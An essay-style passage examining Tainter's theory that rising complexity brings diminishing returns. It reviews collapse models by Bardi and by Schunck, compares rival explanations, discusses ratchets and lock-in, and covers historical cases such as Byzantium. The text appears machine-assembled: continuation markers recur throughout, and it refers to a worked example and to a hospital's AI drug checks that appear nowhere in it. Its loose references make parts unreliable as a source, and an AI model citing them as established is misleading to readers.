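Patents are also weak evidence here. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* cites Anne-Marie Knott's finding that corporate revenue per dollar of research fell by 65 percent in thirty years, even as patenting rose sharply. Firms may now patent things they would once have ignored. Fort and colleagues argue that this would have made patents a worse guide to a firm's growth, but they found that the relationship between patents and growth held steady or strengthened. Their answer is good but incomplete, because they did not establish that patents cause the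 growth. They also acknowledge that the ideas most important for growth might never be patented.

Fort and colleagues did find that, for a given growth in patents, firms grew more slowly after about 2002 than before. They suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure among the other things that affect growth. Tainter could claim this as support, because a society whose inventors do well while its institutions get less out of their inventions sounds much like the one he describes. So far nobody has shown that complexity caused the slowdown.

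The decline that Bloom and his co-authors measured could also come from changes in who does the research. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that average productivity falls temporarily when research expands and draws in people who are less suited to it. If so, easy solutions could be as plentiful as ever. *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable*, an article in Works in Progress, accepts that scientific breakthroughs have become rarer, but warns that the idea of easy discoveries running out is so intuitive that people may stop looking for other causes.

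On balance, keeping progress at a constant percentage rate seems to take more and more researchers in many fields. The reason is unsettled, and forecasts depend on it. If the easy ideas have gone, additional spending will buy less and less progress. If the problem is how people organise research or use its results, they might be able to fix it.

### A model of a society running down a mine

Tainter doubts that quantitative models can capture a society's full complexity, according to Roman, but others have tried. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, treat society as a food chain. In their simplest version, an economy feeds on a stock of resources, such as a silver mine. A larger economy can extract more, but a depleted mine yields less. With R for the resources left and E for the size of the economy, the model is:

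- production = a × R × E
- R falls by the amount of production
- E grows by the amount of production and loses b × E to wear and tear

If a is 0.5, b is 0.1, the mine starts at 1 and the economy starts at 0.01, the economy grows until the mine is down to 0.2. Production peaks earlier, when the loss of ore begins to outweigh the extra digging. The preprint gives a and b as 0.1 and 0.5, but with those values in these equations, the economy would shrink from the start.

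| Moment | Resources left | Size of economy | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production peaks | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.094 |
| Economy peaks | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.049 |
| Economy has shrunk back to 0.34 | 0.045 | 0.34 | 0.008 |

Bardi and colleagues use production to represent the benefit of complexity, and the size of the economy to represent complexity itself. When they plot production against size, the curve rises, levels off and turns down while the economy is still growing, much like Tainter's curve. As the economy shrinks, the curve runs back below its earlier path. In the table, the shrinking economy produces about a twelfth as much as it did at the same size while growing.

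A fuller version has two more stocks, bureaucracy and pollution. Bureaucracy covers the army, the court, the priests and everyone else who doesn't produce. It draws on the economy but also multiplies production by one plus its own size, so it helps at first and later becomes a burden. In this version, decline is usually faster than growth. Bardi and colleagues conclude that cutting the bureaucracy would not return a society to its former prosperity.

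The table shows why this doesn't prove that there is no way back. The smaller economy is poor because the mine is nearly empty, not because of the economy's size. The same loop would appear for a gang of miners with no officials. If the resource regrows, the stocks cycle instead. In the version published in January 2019, the three modellers measure complexity by the size of the economy rather than the bureaucracy, which again suggests that officials have little effect on the shape of the curve.

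Bardi and colleagues also plot real data, including sperm oil against the tonnage of American whaling ships from 1820 to 1880, and the Japanese catch against spending on fishing from 1962 to 2000. The curves have the shape expected of diminishing returns, but a hundred identical ships are hardly more complex than fifty, and hunting whales until few are left is a familiar case of depletion. The model shows that a society living off a finite resource, with no substitute and no planning, will eventually decline. Bardi and colleagues built in all three conditions, and they acknowledge that they did not model a society able to plan ahead.

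### A model of a society that keeps appointing administrators

Schunck and colleagues built a model closer to Tainter's own argument. It has 400 people, joined by random links, who all start as labourers. In each round:

1. A random shock reduces the resource from which they produce energy. Most shocks are small, but a few are severe.
2. If energy per head falls below what people need, the society turns one well-connected labourer into an administrator.
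3. Labourers linked to an administrator become more productive. The administrator stops producing, and a second administrator adds nothing for labourers who already have one.

The energy produced is R × (L^a + c × C^b), where R is the resource after the shock, L is the number of labourers without an administrator and C is the number with one. The multiplier c is greater than 1, so coordination increases the energy produced.

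Returns fall because administrators run out of people to coordinate. Suppose a society has 400 people and each pair has a 2 percent chance of being linked. The first administrator then makes about eight labourers more productive, on average. On Schunck and colleagues' approximation, the fifty-first reaches two or three labourers not already linked to an administrator, and the hundred-and-fifty-first reaches about a quarter of one. Each appointment also removes a labourer, so by then it reduces output. That leaves people short of energy, so the society appoints another administrator, and this continues until all 400 are administrators and nobody produces anything.

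The model illustrates well how a sensible response can become a harmful habit, but it depends on a society that never notices the harm. No administrator in the model can go back to being a labourer, and Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves collapse "hardwired into the system". They defend the rule on the grounds that Tainter thinks deliberate reductions in complexity are uncommon in history and that people find it easier to build power structures than to remove them. Both points are about what usually happens, while the model makes reduction impossible. The model therefore assumes that societies can't step back, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

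When Schunck and colleagues relaxed that rule and let people switch roles at random, collapse became very unlikely once at least one person in the whole society switched per round on average. With more frequent switching, administrators settled at slightly more than half of the population, and the society produced about half the energy it needed. This still counted as survival because the modellers define collapse as zero production. But random switching is a crude form of simplification, and a society that dismissed its latest administrator whenever output fell would presumably do much better.

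Schunck and colleagues cite contrary simulations by Guzmán and co-authors, in which competing premodern societies became less likely to collapse as they grew more complex and farmed more intensively. In that model, the food supply limits the number of warriors, so the ruling class can't grow larger than the food supply can support. Whether complexity makes a simulated society collapse seems to depend mainly on whether the modeller lets complexity grow without limit.

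### Rival explanations of collapse

In Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (2026), Paul Arbair, the pen name of a policy consultant, describes a common criticism of Tainter's theory, that it is too simple, applies to every society and makes collapse almost inevitable. Arbair cites the anthropologist Edmund Leach's review of Tainter's book in the *London Review of Books* as an example. The objection that the theory is too broad is fair, as the different fates of the two halves of the Roman Empire suggest.

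Arbair says that Tainter seemed unwilling to apply the theory to today's societies in interviews in August 2025 and February 2026. Arbair finds this reasonable, since a theory that covers centuries can't be tested on a few years of news. Tainter is less reserved about research. In the seminar that Gilbert reports on, he said that, barring unforeseen developments, innovation was becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable".

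Most other explanations start from something more specific. Roman reviews theories based on depleted resources, invasion, catastrophe and class conflict, and objects to all of them because societies had usually survived such troubles before, often by becoming more complex. Tainter would object in much the same way to blaming Rome's fall on invaders. This objection is weaker than it looks, because shocks differ in size. A town that has survived ten floods can still be destroyed by a much higher one, even if its flood defences are as good as ever.

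Resource depletion deserves more attention than Tainter gave it. Bardi and colleagues note that his 1988 book never mentions the exhaustion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. Emptier mines could have led emperors to debase the coinage even if the cost of government had stayed the same. Bardi and colleagues admit that the evidence on ancient mining is thin, and that a drop in metal production during the third century doesn't prove that the ore had run out.

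Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, blames it on inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that early states rested on domination, and that elites made their societies fragile by extracting ever more wealth. Kemp and Tainter can agree that a farmer is overtaxed, but Tainter's objection is that the tax buys too little, and Kemp's is that it goes to the wrong people. Structural-demographic theory, which Roman associates mainly with Peter Turchin, explains rebellions and revolutions through a combination of elites, population growth and the condition of the state.

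Each of these accounts would lead one to expect somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What should come before a collapse | What would favour it over Tainter's |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (Tainter) | Government costs more and each addition achieves less | – |
| Depletion | Mines, soils or fisheries yield less | Societies with small, cheap governments also fall when the resource runs out |
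| Invasion | Neighbours grow stronger | States with full treasuries fall as often as overstretched ones |
| Inequality and extraction (Kemp) | Wealth moves to the top | Among equally complex states, the more unequal fall sooner |
| Structural-demographic theory | Population grows and more people compete for elite positions | Revolts follow these pressures even where returns hold up |

Better health among ordinary people after a collapse would not settle much, because both Tainter and Kemp expect it.

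Some archaeologists doubt that "collapse" is the right word for what Tainter sees as the loss of a civilisation. They point to people who abandoned their kings and cities but kept their villages, languages and beliefs, as many Maya did. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Tainter does not claim that a people vanished. But it also affects the evidence, because a graph of palaces and monuments overstates the loss if most of a society's working arrangements survived the fall of its government.

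Statistical studies of many states can avoid the arguments over single cases. Marten Scheffer and co-authors studied how long premodern states lasted, and found that a state's risk of ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. The rise fits Tainter's picture of burdens that build up over time, but it would also fit almost any process of slow decay, including growing inequality. The levelling off is harder for his theory to explain, because returns that keep falling should make the risk keep rising. One possible explanation is that the weaker states fall early and leave the sturdier ones, so the average risk can stay flat even while each surviving state becomes more fragile. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how complex each state was and what resources that complexity required, as well as how old the state was.

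## Why going back costs more than going forward

The society in the worked example would be 18 a year better off if it cut its complexity from 64 back to 25, but the move itself may be too expensive. The exit cost is the one-off cost of moving back to a simpler arrangement, including losses during the change. Here it might include pensions for dismissed officials, repairs to whatever their work had replaced, and the harvests farmers lose while they learn to manage alone.

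### What counts as a ratchet

A ratchet is a process in which taking a step costs little and reversing it costs much more. Suppose a new system would cost a town 20 to adopt and 100 to remove, and the town council weighs costs and benefits over four years. The council will adopt the system if it brings in more than 5 a year, but will remove it only if that would save more than 25 a year. So if the system earns 10 a year at first and later loses 10 a year, the council will adopt it and then keep it. If adopting it had also cost 100, the council would have been slow to move in either direction, which is ordinary inertia.

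Other things also keep people where they are, and writers on technology often run them together.

| Term | What it means | What would get people to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Going back costs much more than going forward did | A lower exit cost or a larger gain |
| Lock-in | Leaving alone is costly, even if all would gain by leaving together | Enough others leaving at the same time |
| Sunk cost | People have already paid for what they have, and running it costs less than replacing it | The equipment wearing out |
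| Path dependence | Past events shape the outcome, as well as present conditions | It depends on what keeps the outcome in place |
| Preference | People like what they have better | A change of taste or a better alternative |

Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the most common railway gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to a coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience, which makes the gauge path dependent. Sunk cost in the original equipment can't explain why the gauge survives, because none of that equipment is still in use. Lock-in explains it better, because wheels have to fit the track, railways almost never replace all of both at once, and each line benefits from matching its neighbours. But the gauge is not a ratchet towards complexity, since a railway with wider track is no simpler than one with narrower track.

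It is hard to tell whether people keep a technology because they prefer it or because they can't easily go back. Suppose Anna and Ben both say they could never give up electricity. Anna lives in a farmhouse with a wood stove, oil lamps and a hand pump over the well. She could switch off the mains tonight with little disruption, but keeps it because she likes hot showers. Ben lives on the fourteenth floor of a block where electric pumps bring up the water and electric heaters warm the rooms. To live without electricity, he would have to move house and probably change jobs, which he can't afford to do.

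If Ben would give up electricity once somebody else covered his whole exit cost, then the cost was keeping him. If he would still stay, he prefers electricity, just as Anna does, and has never had reason to notice his high exit cost. The survival of a technology is therefore poor evidence of a ratchet. Hardly anyone gives up electricity, but that could be true whether the exit cost was enormous or zero.

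### When stepping back is worth it

Stepping back is worthwhile for a decision-maker if

yearly gain × number of years the decision-maker looks ahead > exit cost

With a gain of 18 a year, the society recovers the exit cost of 100 after about 5.6 years. A government that looks only four years ahead counts a gain of 72, which is less than the exit cost, so it does not make the move, even though the society would be 80 ahead after ten years.

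Breaking even may take longer in practice. If the savings start only after a two-year changeover, the society breaks even after 7.6 years. People also tend to value a gain next year above the same gain in ten years, so *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), a short online essay, compares the cost of switching with the discounted value of the gain. Without the two-year delay, the society breaks even after about 6.7 years at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and never does at 18 percent or more.

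A short horizon matters less if the government can borrow. Repaying a ten-year loan of 100 at 5 percent interest would take about 13 a year, which leaves 5 of the 18 from the first year. But a society at 64 may have no reserves and poor credit, so it may be unable to borrow for the change that would restore its finances.

The condition also suggests why, as Tainter observed, people simplify mainly when they can't carry on as before. If a crisis raises the yearly gain from simplifying to 30, the government with the four-year horizon counts a total gain of 120 and simplifies. But a crisis can also shorten the horizon. A ruler who expects a coup within two years counts a gain of only 60 and will probably leave the problem to a successor.

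### Officials and owners who would lose

The people who decide may not be the ones who gain. Suppose the net gain of 18 combines a gain of 25 for farmers with a loss of 7 for officials. If the officials decide, they will refuse even when the exit cost is zero. The farmers could offer them a pension of 7 a year and still be 18 better off. But officials who give up their posts would lose the power to enforce the payments.

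British railways had a similar problem with coal. Until the mid-twentieth century they carried it in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The return to society would have been about 24 percent a year, enough to repay the investment in roughly four years. But the change would not have been profitable for the railways, partly because regulations required them either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until a large proportion of the old wagons had gone.

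Van Vleck had earlier defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them. Railways replaced the wagons only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the collieries. Although larger wagons were an improvement, owners can block a retreat in the same way. The change followed quickly once the gains and losses fell to the same owner, which shows how to remove the obstacle.

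Rulers can also be stuck with spending they would gladly cut. Tainter writes that leaders constantly need to maintain their legitimacy, which takes material benefits such as Aurelian's free bread and pork. But the need for popularity doesn't always protect complexity, since a ruler whose subjects hate the tax collectors might win more support by dismissing some of them.

### Networks that nobody can leave alone

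People may also stay with an arrangement because everyone else uses it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. Small inducements to individual drivers would probably not get them to change, because anyone who switched alone would be driving into oncoming traffic.

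*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how an early lead can lock in a technology. People arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In Puffert's version, people who prefer A get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B get the reverse. Everyone also gets 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, the extra benefit from its lead is greater than 2, so even people who prefer B choose A.

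*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, treats the lead as a random walk that ends when it reaches either limit. If both kinds of people are equally likely to arrive, a lead of just ten gives A about a 74 percent chance of winning. (The appendix prints the formula for this case with A and B swapped.)

In Arthur's model, each person chooses once and never switches. To see what switching would involve, suppose that 100 people use A, which gives each of them a benefit of 10 plus 0.1 for each person using it, and that B would give each of its users 14 plus 0.1 for each person using it.

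| People who have moved to B | Payoff on A | Payoff on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 15 | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| 30 | 17 | 17 |
| 60 | 14 | 20 |
| 100 | – | 24 |

Everyone would gain 4 by moving together, but anyone who moved alone would drop from about 20 to 14. Once 30 people have moved, the rest will follow by choice. An organiser who paid each of those 30 the gap between A and B when they moved would spend about 93 in total, if the moves followed each other quickly. The whole group would then gain 400 a year. A subsidy of 5 for anyone who moves would achieve nothing, because the first person needs at least 6.

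The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who criticised Arthur's work, argued that people with foresight will find ways to switch to a better technology. For example, a company that owned the better technology could sell it below cost to early users and raise the price later. If nobody manages the switch, they thought, it probably costs more than it is worth, which makes the seemingly inferior technology the best choice available.

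The QWERTY keyboard, the most famous example, gives them some support. It is slower than the rival Dvorak layout, but Puffert cites estimates that put the difference between 2 and 10 percent, and he accepts that the benefits of switching would not cover the costs. He replies that people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better, and he points to the coal wagons, where bad rules had made switching expensive.

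Farming offers a closer parallel to stepping back. Some farmers would like to rely less on chemical sprays and more on insects that eat pests, but spray drifting from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible. The farms in a district could still make the change together. This lock-in has sometimes ended after pests became resistant to the chemicals and spraying became less worthwhile.

Lock-in keeps people using whatever most others use, so a simple standard can be as hard to leave as a complex one. It obstructs simplification only where most users have already adopted the more complex arrangement.

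### Habit and radical monopoly

Habit also makes it harder to give up a technology. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years will get lost for a few weeks without it. This difficulty fades, which helps to distinguish habit from preference. If the driver still wants the device back after a year of finding the way without trouble, the reason is preference rather than habit.

The social critic Ivan Illich described a more stubborn obstacle in people's surroundings. In an ordinary monopoly, one brand dominates a market. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) used "radical monopoly" for the dominance of a whole type of product, which meets a pressing need and "excludes nonindustrial activities from competition". He wrote that cars could practically rule out walking and cycling in Los Angeles and eliminate river traffic in Thailand. Highways cut through neighbourhoods, and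 distances grow because planners assume that people will drive. Even someone who has never driven needs a car after moving to such a city.

A radical monopoly is harder to undo than the lock-in between A and B, where B became attractive as soon as enough people had moved. If every driver in Los Angeles gave up driving, the shops would still be miles away. People would have to rebuild parts of the city, and no individual can pay for that.

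Illich relies on examples and does not measure how complete the monopoly is. One possible measure is how many of a household's weekly errands its members can finish on foot in half an hour. He also thought people could reverse the trend by putting tools under political control. Illich criticizes industrialism, while Cleaver, writing as an autonomist Marxist in *Industrialism or Capitalism?*, criticizes capitalism. If ownership is the problem, the same machines might leave more room for alternatives under different owners.

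### Rivals

The payback condition also fits Tainter's argument that a state which simplifies alone risks being conquered by a neighbour. Suppose simplifying would save a state 18 a year but raise its yearly risk of conquest by 4 percentage points, and conquest would cost it 500. The added risk amounts to an expected loss of 20 a year, which is more than the saving, so the state would be worse off even if the exit cost were zero.

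Tainter thinks the Maya and Mycenaean states were caught in this kind of competitive spiral. They were what archaeologists call "peer polities", states that deal with each other on roughly equal terms. In his account, each kept spending on armies and organisation to keep up with the others, until they all ran out of resources and collapsed at about the same time. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence about whether the rulers could have chosen to withdraw, since nobody knows whether any of them wanted to.

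Rival states have a harder problem than the users of A. Once everyone had moved to B, nobody would want to go back, so the users only need to agree on a date to switch. If rival states all cut their armies, each would be tempted to rearm in secret and attack the others, so they would need an agreement they could check and enforce.

Rivalry between states may also change what ordinary people ask for. Tainter suggests that European peasants had little to gain by breaking away from a state, because another much like it would have taken them over. Instead, they pressed for a share in its decisions to get a better return on their taxes. He offers this as an idea worth investigating, and notes that a similar rivalry in ancient China produced an ideology of good government rather than political participation.

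Tainter probably overstates how closely a state must match its rivals' complexity. In the same chapter, he suggests that old states lose to "less complex peoples, who invest in little but warfare". A state has to match its rivals' strength, but it may manage that with fewer officials if many of its current ones contribute nothing to its defence. Byzantium, for example, simplified while it had powerful enemies on its borders.

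### People and skills that depend on the new arrangement

Added complexity can support a larger population, which then depends on it to survive. Suppose a valley feeds 10,000 people on rain alone and 30,000 with irrigation. The population grew over generations as farmers dug the canals, and nobody had to go hungry. If the canals closed in a single year, 20,000 people would have to leave or starve. If the population instead shrank by 1 percent a year, it would return to 10,000 in about 110 years without anyone being driven out. A slow enough retreat need not be a catastrophe, but few governments plan a century ahead.

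Tainter notes that collapse may be a clear disaster only for people who can't produce their own food. They were a minority in ancient empires but are nearly everyone in industrial countries, so going back has probably become harder. This applies only to the complexity people need to survive, such as the canals that water a valley's crops. The valley may still be able to give up other complexity, such as a ceremonial guard for the minister in charge of the canals.

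Going back can also cost more than going forward because the old skills and equipment may have been lost. People can build a new arrangement while the old one still works, and return to the old one if the new one fails. To go back later, they have to rebuild the old arrangement while relying on the new one. In Illich's Thai example, the boatmen would have retired once roads replaced the river traffic, and their children would have learned to drive.

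The exit cost therefore tends to rise with time. Suppose a town would save 18 a year by returning to boats, and its council counts only the next four years of savings, a total of 72. If the exit cost starts at 20 and rises by 10 a year, the council can justify returning after five years, when the exit cost is 70, but not after six, when it is 80. The council has the same legal power to return in both years. The hospital that gave its drug checks to AI could end up in the same position.

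Going back doesn't have to keep getting harder. The town could pay a few boatmen to keep working, or learn from towns that never gave up their boats. Relearning an old method is also usually easier than inventing it, because people already know that it works.

### How technologies gain parts

Engineers often improve a technology by adding systems to get round its limitations. Arthur (2008) calls this "structural deepening", and he developed the idea further in a book the following year. His main example is the jet engine. Arthur (1993), in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?*, calls the turbojet that Frank Whittle designed in the early 1930s "beautifully simple". Engines that run hotter can produce more power, but turbine blades melt at very high temperatures, so engineers added a cooling system. They added other systems so that engines could cope with changing conditions or do a wider range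 of jobs. By Arthur's figures, Whittle's 1936 prototype had a few hundred parts, while a modern engine has over 22,000 and is dozens of times as powerful.

An added system can be hard to remove because the rest of the design comes to depend on it. Without its cooling system, an aircraft engine would have to run at a lower temperature and might no longer lift the aircraft designed around it. Engineers who added systems one at a time may therefore have to remove several at once and lose the performance those systems made possible.

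Even so, Arthur (1993) says in *On the Evolution of Complexity* that structural deepening, or growth by adding subsystems, is reversible and that complexity may collapse from time to time. The jet engine, for example, was a simpler design that replaced an elaborate one. By the 1930s, piston aircraft engines had accumulated many cylinders, superchargers and other additions. Arthur points out in *Where Darwin doesn't fit* that the jet did not come from steadily accumulating changes to the piston engine. It worked on a different principle, so its designers could leave out much of what piston engines had needed, and aircraft became faster.

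Replacement avoids most of the harm of abandoning a technology because people get something better without giving up what they relied on. But it depends on an invention, and nobody can order one in advance. The jet engine also stayed simple only until engineers began to improve it. Counting its parts leaves out the alloys and factories it needed, so some of the complexity may have moved elsewhere, as in Slee's reply to Shirky.

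### Ratchets in computing

Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, apply the idea of a ratchet to digital technology. They want "digital de-escalation", meaning that societies slow, stop or reverse the spread of computing, and they describe three ratchets that stand in its way:

- **Social:** People are attached to their devices and also depend on them, because it is hard to deal with the state or keep up with friends without them. Girard and colleagues regard this as an extreme form of Illich's radical monopoly.
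- **Technological:** Networks become more valuable as they grow, as in Arthur's model, and the people who run them work to expand them.
- **Political:** Leaders risk their legitimacy if they take away comforts, and dismantling a technology brings few benefits in the short term.

Most of their case is argument rather than evidence. They reviewed 15 articles and did not measure any exit costs. They also excluded articles they considered rooted in a growth paradigm or in the current approach to computing, so they were unlikely to find reports that people can easily give up a digital service or keep it because they like it. Their figures, such as a 40 percent yearly increase in data storage, show that computing is growing, but a popular technology would be expected to grow with or without a ratchet.

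The political ratchet is the least convincing. Girard and colleagues say that leaders can't withdraw comforts because the public might overthrow them, but also that most people have no influence on the political system. A public strong enough to defend its comforts could presumably also demand that leaders withdraw some of them. Girard and colleagues are also inconsistent about how hard the ratchets are to reverse. They call de-escalation "impossible" in a society where nobody is in control, then say that the obstacles are not insurmountable and cite Tainter's evidence that some past societies chose to become simpler.

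The social ratchet is more plausible because it explains why a technology can be hard to give up even for people who dislike it. Someone who dislikes computers may still need one to claim a benefit or make an appointment. Girard and colleagues propose that communities map what they depend on, decide together what to give up, and work out how to live without it. This would in effect survey how hard those technologies are to give up, providing the evidence their argument lacks.

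Research on AI has a similar gap. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list path dependence among the mechanisms that make AI's environmental harms worse. They combined a literature review with six interviews, which they describe as illustrations rather than evidence.

A direct test would compare what a tax office spent to move its forms online with what it would spend to serve everyone on paper again. If going back would cost many times as much, the office is in a ratchet, whether or not people like the online forms.

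## Societies and industries that did step back

Societies are unlikely to step back from something that is very hard to give up, but some states and industries have done so. Tainter's main example is the Byzantine Empire in the seventh century. Other cases involve a single technology, such as firearms in Japan or nuclear power in Germany. In each case it matters whether people did without something or only replaced it, who bore the burden, whether rivals could take advantage, and whether the retreat lasted.

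### Byzantium after the conquests

In the mid-sixth century the Byzantine Empire was the largest state in western Eurasia. A hundred years later it had lost three-quarters of its land, according to John Haldon's *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016). Tainter starts with the plague of 541, which killed between a quarter and a third of the population, including many taxpayers. Early in the next century the Persians took Syria, Palestine and Egypt. The emperor Heraclius halved pay in 616 and debased the coinage, which helped him fight the war that won the provinces back. In 636 Arab forces crushed the Byzantine army, and the empire lost the same provinces permanently.

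Around 659 the government halved military pay again, to a quarter of the old rate. The cut would have been just enough to keep as many soldiers as before if revenue had fallen in proportion to territory. But the lost provinces were the wealthiest, so revenue probably fell further, and Tainter says the government could not pay even the quarter rate. It gave soldiers land instead, on condition that they and their heirs served in the army. The treasury then had less money to collect and hand out, so it needed only a simpler administration. The emperors also merged provincial civil government into the military commands.

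Some of this only moved the cost from the treasury to the soldiers' households. Suppose a soldier needs 10 units a year, and farmers pay 12 in tax to support him because assessing, collecting and transporting the tax uses up 2. If he lives off his own farm instead, the treasury spends 12 less, but society saves only 2, because his household now provides the other 10. He also has less time to train. Complexity did fall, since fewer people stood between the harvest and the army, but by less than one would infer from the treasury's accounts.

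Tainter thinks the change revived the empire. Soldiers produced wealth as well as consuming it, and they fought better because they were defending their own farms. The Byzantines regained Greece and the southern Balkans in the eighth century, nearly doubled their territory after 840, and reached the Danube again in the early eleventh century.

### A choice, or a collapse that the state survived

Historians are less sure than Tainter that soldiers received land in the 650s. The military historian Warren Treadgold, on whose work Tainter partly relies, proposes when and why they received it, but this has long been a major unresolved question in the history of the Byzantine army. The surviving documents date from after the 650s. A ruling by the emperors Leo III and Constantine V, from between 720 and 741, deals with soldiers who had married into a household. If the marriage failed, the soldier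 kept his pay and booty, but his father-in-law could reclaim what he had spent on the soldier's weapons, upkeep and clothing. So by then families were bearing part of the cost of the army, while the state still paid wages. Registers of military households probably go back to the later eighth century. In 949 an emperor first fixed how much property such a household needed, requiring 288 gold coins' worth for a cavalryman.

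*The Organisation and Support of an Expeditionary Force*, an essay on Byzantine logistics, describes the new way of recruiting and maintaining soldiers as clearly in place by the ninth century. The historian Ralph-Johannes Lilie has called the process a two-hundred-year reform. If he is right, successive governments arrived at a simpler, cheaper state by improvising, not by following an emperor's design. That still counts as simplification if officials controlled the steps, but it is weak evidence that a government can choose a lower level of complexity and move to it.

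A stronger objection is that emperors did not choose many of the empire's losses. Enemies took the provinces, and raids and poverty emptied the towns. Tainter himself reports that cities across Anatolia shrank to fortified hilltops, that few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic, and that literature dwindled to little more than lives of saints. *The Empire That Would Not Die* describes how, in the areas worst hit by war, farm output fell and people relied more on cereals and livestock than on the older mixture that included olives and walnuts. Only the cuts to pay and administration meet the test that an institution chose the reduction, controlled it and survived it.

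Those cuts also don't fully explain the empire's survival. Constantinople was close enough to Anatolia to send money and troops there, and the Taurus mountains made it hard for Arab armies to support themselves on the Byzantine side, as deRosen (2024) notes in a review of Haldon's work. The same government lost Africa and most of Italy, where it had no such advantages. Haldon also credits provincial elites, whom the emperors persuaded to keep the tax system and the army going.

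Saving money on the army weakened the empire's defence. Commanders had to station troops wherever a district could feed them, so counter-attacks were slow to organise and defence was often fragmented, according to *Survival of the Slimmest?*, a study of how the empire withstood the Islamic conquests. Tainter writes that Arab forces raided Asia Minor nearly every year for two centuries, and that thousands of people hid in underground cities. Rivals therefore did exploit the empire's weakness, and although they failed to destroy it, the villagers of Anatolia suffered much of the harm that came from spending less on defence.

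Whether to call this a collapse depends on the definition. In *Demystifying Collapse* (2020), Haldon, Chase and colleagues propose four conditions:

- the society loses its identity, meaning its main groups, institutions and economic relationships;
- it does so within years or decades rather than centuries;
- the consequences are lasting and irreversible;
- it loses a great deal of its "capital", such as population, trade and knowledge.

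Byzantium meets the last condition, and it lost territory fast enough to meet the second. But it still had an emperor, a church, Roman law and a tax system, so it fails the first. Haldon and colleagues would call this kind of slower, patchier change a transformation. Their definition shares a weakness with Tainter's, though, because a state that survives will usually have kept some of its identity. A critic could accept the term "transformation" and still say that emperors mostly made the best of a disaster.

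Haldon and colleagues also raise the possibility that archaeologists have mistaken some deliberate retreats for collapses. If so, simplification may have been less rare than Tainter believes. Some peoples of the American Southwest have oral histories in which their ancestors left large settlements because the time had come to move on. Archaeologists who find only the empty buildings may call that a collapse. In Cambodia, the elite moved away from Angkor over a long period while the Khmer empire continued with a different centre. But oral histories can make a forced departure sound like a decision, so nobody can say how many deliberate retreats there were.

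Byzantium shows that a complex state can cut back without collapsing, at least in its army and administration. The retreat was temporary. As the empire recovered, it added rules about military property, and in the eleventh century it increasingly accepted money in place of military service and hired professional soldiers.

### States that kept paying

European states between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries also faced dangerous neighbours and responded by adding complexity. When siege guns made stone castles vulnerable, engineers built low, thick walls with angled bastions. Siena spent so much on such walls against Florence that it couldn't afford an army, and it lost its independence. According to Tainter, several states increased their armies tenfold between 1500 and 1700, and the cost of putting one soldier in the field rose by 500 percent in the decades before 1630. James IV of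 Scotland spent almost half a year's income on a single warship, the *Great Michael*, and a tenth of his annual budget on seamen's wages. Interest on war loans rose from 18 percent in the 1520s to 49 percent in the 1550s.

Little of this brought lasting security, because any rival with money could buy the same guns and mercenaries. Tainter thinks the Europeans could keep going only because foreign lands and new fuels gave them an energy subsidy. He also credits ingenuity, but stresses luck, since the new resources happened to be there. The people whose land and labour supplied those resources bore much of the burden. Because these states avoided having to simplify, their history doesn't show that they couldn't have done it.

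Tainter draws on these cases for his seven strategies for coping with complexity. The strategies differ considerably in how they would affect the complexity a society already has.

| Strategy | Tainter's example or explanation | Effect on existing complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Be aware of it | Managers learn how complexity builds up | None directly |
| Don't solve the problem | Congress stops funding a particle accelerator | None, but prevents an addition |
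| Accept the cost and pay it | Higher taxes or prices | Maintains it |
| Find subsidies | Fossil fuels | Maintains it and pays for more |
| Shift or defer the cost | Debased coins, budget deficits | Maintains it and hides the cost |
| Connect costs and benefits | Accurate information reaches the people who decide | Slows growth, and might prompt cuts |
| Recalibrate or revolutionise | Steam engines, coal and railways | Replaces some of it with something more productive |

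He considers all of them temporary, because new problems keep arising. Connecting costs and benefits seems the most useful for a society that wants to step back, since a manager who never hears that a nurse is staying late to fill in a form has no reason to drop it. The Byzantine land grants arguably did something similar, because the soldiers who lived off the farms also had to defend them.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

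Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and massed gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then abandoned an advanced weapon and returned to the sword, an almost unique choice. In his account, the Tokugawa government brought gunmaking under central control from 1607 and let it dwindle, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. After the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, Japanese armies hardly fought with guns for two centuries. Perrin hoped that countries with nuclear weapons might learn from this.

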